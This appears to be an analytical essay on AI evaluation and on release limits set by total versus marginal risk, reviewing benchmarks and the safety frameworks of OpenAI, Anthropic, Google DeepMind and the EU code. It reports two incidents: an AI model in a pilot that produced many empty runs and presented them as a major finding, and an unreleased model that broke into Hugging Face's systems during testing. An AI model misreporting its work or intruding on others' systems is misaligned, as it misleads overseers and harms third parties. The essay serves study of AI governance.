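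*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in the October round, at 65%. A model with that score may have met only the easier items, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models under test. An employer would reject a report with that error, however many other items it met.

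*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so a buyer who relied on the index would have expected little difference between them at this kind of work.

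Part of that gap could be due to the small number of tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, so completely succeeding rather than completely failing on one task moves the average by 9 points. But an index can also hide real differences by averaging over them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, so it was the better model for a software company despite its lower overall score.

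Index scores can also change over time. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166. The model had not changed, so Epoch probably recalculated the index with new results. A 2-point gap between two models means little if one model's score can move that far without any change to the model.

Epoch's employee standard is less exposed to this, but its set of tasks is not completely fixed. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it is sensible in a test of what AI still can't do, but it means that "no model passed any task" partly reflects the removal of tasks that models had learned to pass. To measure how much of its work AI can do, Epoch would have to keep such tasks in the total.

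### How fixed tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of programming ability for 18 months. The model being tested tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and a set of tests then checks each fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and developers routinely reported their models' scores when they released them.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) explained that OpenAI abandoned the benchmark because models had seen some of its problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

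Faulty tests and leaked answers distort scores in different ways. A test that demands a feature the task never mentioned can fail every model that hasn't seen the answer. If all the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro had this fault, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, but the ranking of weaker models might still be roughly right. Leaked answers help some models more than others, so they can change the ranking as well as the scores. When a task has both faults, a model that has memorized the expected answer can pass where a better programmer would fail.

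A test can also stop being useful because models do too well on it. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, most benchmarks reach this point within months, and very good ones last a year or two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Neither test leaves much room to show that a later model is better.

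That is a serious loss for anyone who wants to rank the leading models, but it matters less when a test is used to check whether models reach a pass mark. If a clinic tests whether a chatbot warns about dangerous drug combinations, it wants every model to score 100%, and the test will still catch a new version that does worse. The clinic has to retire the test only if the questions leak or medical advice changes. It can guard against leaks by keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly.

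Users of public tests need evidence that someone has looked for such faults. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks. The second score is especially useful because it shows whether the faults change the models' ranking or only their scores. Few tests may be ready to meet this standard. Mantell and Stewart list eight benchmarks as newly reviewed by Epoch, of which one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

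### Which people set the human level

Many fixed standards are based on human performance, so a model's result depends on which people set the standard. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard on that or any other task. The Claude models' result could be described as human level only if the comparison is with contractors rather than specialist employees.

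A chart can compare models with more than one level of human performance. For a benchmark with 21 possible objectives, Epoch AI marks the scores of the best and the average human participant on its charts. A model that scores between the two may be better than most of the participants, but it is worse than the best one. The average still depends on who volunteered and how much practice they had.

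The quantity measured matters too. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to solve unfamiliar environments, people and models can both finish a level but need very different numbers of actions. OpenAI's launch post for *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as calling the model's performance effectively human-level because it beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence about learning in those environments, and it doesn't conflict with the model's 65% on Epoch's work, where the human baseline was an experienced employee and the rubric covered judgement and presentation.

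The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work with work that paid professionals have already delivered. Its projects are real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the professionals needed an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. Human judges compare the two versions of each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

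Each verdict compares a model's work with a professional's, but the professional's work never changes, so the rate can show progress over time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the index first appeared to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, so not all of the increase came from the models themselves.

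Matching the professional's work isn't quite the same standard as satisfying a client. A client might accept a plainer logo than the professional's, in which case the rate understates what AI could sell, or might have been unhappy with the professional's logo too. The rate also counts a $200 job the same as a $5,000 one. Scale AI puts the median project value at $200 and the average at $632.60, so an agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50% but earn less than a sixth of the total value.

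Short tasks set a different human standard from long projects. GDPval, another test based on paid work, includes jobs such as answering a customer's question about a savings plan by email, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. A model that matches a professional on that task may fall far short of one on a 29-hour architecture project, even if both results are reported as measures of human-level work.

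Sometimes the baseline is a single person's judgment. *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier trial at Epoch AI, counted a task as done if the researcher whose job it was would want to use the result. That is an excellent standard for deciding whether to give that researcher the tool. To apply it to someone else's job, an evaluator would have to ask whether that person would accept the same work. Having a second person grade the results would show how much the grades depend on one person's taste.

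### Matching the procedure to the question

The table pairs common questions with the procedure that answers them most directly, and with the information that readers need to interpret the answer.

| Question | Procedure | What to publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new version better than the current one? | Compare the two directly | The number of wins, losses and ties |
| Which of several models do users prefer? | Run a tournament, with each pair in both orders | How many private versions each developer tried |
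| Where does one more model belong in a long list? | Use a middling anchor or a few well-matched opponents | How often the anchor separates other models |
| Can a model do this job without correction? | Set a pass mark on new tasks from the job | Who set the mark, and which tasks they removed |
| How far have models improved in three years? | Keep one test, or one set of human work, unchanged | Checks for leaks, and any changes in tools or rules |

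A clinic choosing a chatbot has to decide which models are good enough to use and which of those is best. As with an overseer's proposals, it should apply the fixed standard first, so that it compares only models it could use.

Storing every model's answers helps evaluators detect a change of judge and lets them compare the old answers with a new anchor when the previous one becomes too weak. OpenAI's audits suggest storing the tests too, so that others can rescore old solutions after someone repairs a broken task.

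## Setting release limits by total risk or added risk

Before releasing a model, a developer also has to decide whether it is too dangerous. The developer can set a fixed limit on the total risk the model poses, or limit its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and tools.

Suppose that if a developer releases a new AI model, criminals will use it in 60 serious cyberattacks a year, 50 of which would have happened anyway with other models. The new model's total risk is 60 attacks a year, and its marginal risk is 10. A limit of 20 attacks a year would prevent the release if it applied to total risk, but not if it applied to marginal risk.

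### The debate over open-weight models

Marginal risk became a common term in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once such a model is public, its developer can't recall it or see what people do with it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that warnings about these models needed to compare them with existing technology. For example, a model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if a search engine finds the same explanation.

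Kapoor and colleagues proposed that analysts first describe the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. Analysts should then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that existing research was not good enough to show how large the added risk was, which doesn't mean the risk was small.

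The argument for using marginal risk is that refusing to release what people can already get prevents little harm. In the example, withholding the model prevents 10 attacks, not 60, and deprives legitimate users of it. The argument is strongest when the existing model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. If the existing model is hosted, a rival could add better safeguards later, but an open-weight model released because of that comparison would remain available permanently.

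Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model would enable the same 60 attacks. The first release adds 60 attacks and the second adds none. If each company expects the other to release, each can calculate that its own marginal risk is zero, and both release their models. The same difficulty arose in the examples of Batman's heart attack and the cannonball.

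### How small additions accumulate

The new model in the example raises the number of attacks from 100 to 110, an increase of 10%. Now suppose that nine more releases follow, and each adds 10% to the risk left by the last. If $R_0$ is the risk at the start, the risk after $n$ releases is

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n.$$

| Release | Attacks per year | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the start |
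|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

Every step looks equally small, but the total risk reaches 2.6 times its starting level. This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as in the stepwise baseline for side effects.

A fixed reference date keeps small increases from building up past the limit if developers compare total risk with the risk on that date. If the limit is 10% above the starting level and each release raises the current risk by 10%, the second release would fail because it brings the total increase to 21%. Measuring each release's added risk separately against the starting level isn't enough, because if that level is 100 attacks and every release may add 10, ten releases would still double the total.

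An overall ceiling also works. With a ceiling of 150 attacks, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. But the ceiling has to cover every developer. If five companies release two models each, each company is responsible for only two of the ten steps, and a company that counts only its own models could miss most of the increase.

A fixed date becomes outdated. A developer may have to guard against help that free models have been giving for years, and those safeguards will prevent little harm. Moving the date forward saves that effort but also accepts all the risk added since the original date, so whoever moves it should publish the size of that increase.

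### The EU's code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers who sign it should manage the most serious risks from their models. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the developer weighs a model's risks against predetermined criteria for how much overall risk is acceptable for release. The assessment also has to consider developments elsewhere in AI, such as new designs that make models more capable.

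A developer can be excused from some requirements if its model compares well with another on safety. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption from independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. The test for similarity includes comparable benchmark scores. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

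This comparison is more cautious than one based on marginal risk, because the reference model must have met the code's standard, not just be on the market. Small differences could still accumulate if a model that qualified by similarity then served as the reference for the next one. A regulator can prevent that by accepting only fully assessed models as references.

### OpenAI's clause on other developers

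OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two fixed capability thresholds, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then can't release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, safeguards must be in place even during development.

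Because of the 2021 date, a dangerous capability still counts as dangerous even if rivals' newer models already have it. If five other chatbots already help novices build a known weapon, a sixth that does so still reaches High.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

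Being more protective than a careless rival is a low standard, so most of the protection comes from the condition on overall risk. But that condition gives no number for "meaningfully", and OpenAI applies it to each adjustment separately. Several adjustments could each pass and still add up to a meaningful increase in risk, as in the table. OpenAI could prevent this by comparing the risk after each adjustment with the risk before the first one.

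OpenAI added the clause in April 2025. The original framework, from December 2023, allowed release only if a model's risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in what other developers release.

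OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with EU and Californian law. It keeps the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical weapons but applies to smaller disasters, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework's passage on accepting risk refers to fixed tiers and safety margins and makes no allowance for what rivals have released.

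### Anthropic's move away from a fixed limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment applied regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic dropped it when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still describes what would keep catastrophic risk low, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges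 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The policy now allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the risk its own models add, even if the industry's total risk is high. In that case, Anthropic must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, however little its own models add. These reports would let outsiders see total risk growing, but they don't set a limit on it.

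Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that could automate the company's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

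Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak protections, which is also when a limit would hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds include their own reference points. One covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic assesses this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so newer models can't raise the baseline.

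For AI research, there are two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to become, plausibly because of automation, twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI doubles it, the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic clarified in July that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The choice suits that purpose, but until models can replace the whole research staff, the threshold may not show how much of the research already depends on AI.

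### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also begins with fixed levels, called critical capability levels, at which models could pose severe risks. The previous version, from September 2025, made most of these levels part of the criteria for accepting risk. The levels for misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, were exploratory and had no explicit acceptance criteria.

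Google DeepMind (2025) said the September update added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026, version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels and stronger security, but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. A fixed level can't prevent drift by itself if the same company also decides whether a model has reached it and nobody checks that decision.

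### Objections to fixed limits

Total risk is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that an unreleased model will enable. Added risk is no easier to measure, since it requires estimating the risk both with and without the model. Suppose a developer estimates 110 attacks with its model and 100 without it, each with a standard error of 30. If the errors are independent, the difference of 10 has a standard error of about 42. Errors that affect both estimates equally would cancel, leaving those that concern only the new model.

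Developers avoid part of this problem by basing limits on capabilities, which they can test before release. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, who can reduce it by testing better. But in 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. It now asks for an argument that a model is safe, which is more flexible but leaves more room for the company to persuade itself that the model is safe.

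The other main objection is that precautions take time and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or piece of text, during its most capable training runs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this needs roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. A competitor that skipped these precautions could use the time and computing power to build a better model.

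These drawbacks are real, but a careful developer won't necessarily fall behind. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, still tied for first place in Epoch AI's October test of real work despite a short pause. That is little evidence about a year-long pause, but it suggests that a developer can accept some delay before marginal risk becomes a good reason to go ahead. The best way to address the drawbacks is to apply the same limit to everyone. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide whether each leading developer's safety case is adequate.

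*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and the second is a form of drift across the industry, in which one company's weaker promise becomes the standard for the next.

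### Decisions on actual models

A comparison with rival models influenced at least one release. Before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI had researchers train a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that this version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could already do.

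The researchers wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to release. Because the model also appeared to be below OpenAI's fixed threshold, the case doesn't show that the company would have released it based on marginal risk alone. The case also didn't involve the clause on lowering safeguards.

Astra was a test of the fixed threshold. On August 7, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the model after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. In September, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra soon with stronger safeguards, and would at first give only a group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

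The threshold therefore led to a delay and tighter restrictions, regardless of what rivals' models could do. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Experience with a real model may well justify better rules. To show whether the new rules are also looser, OpenAI could assess Astra and its successors under both versions and publish any case where a model passes only the new one.
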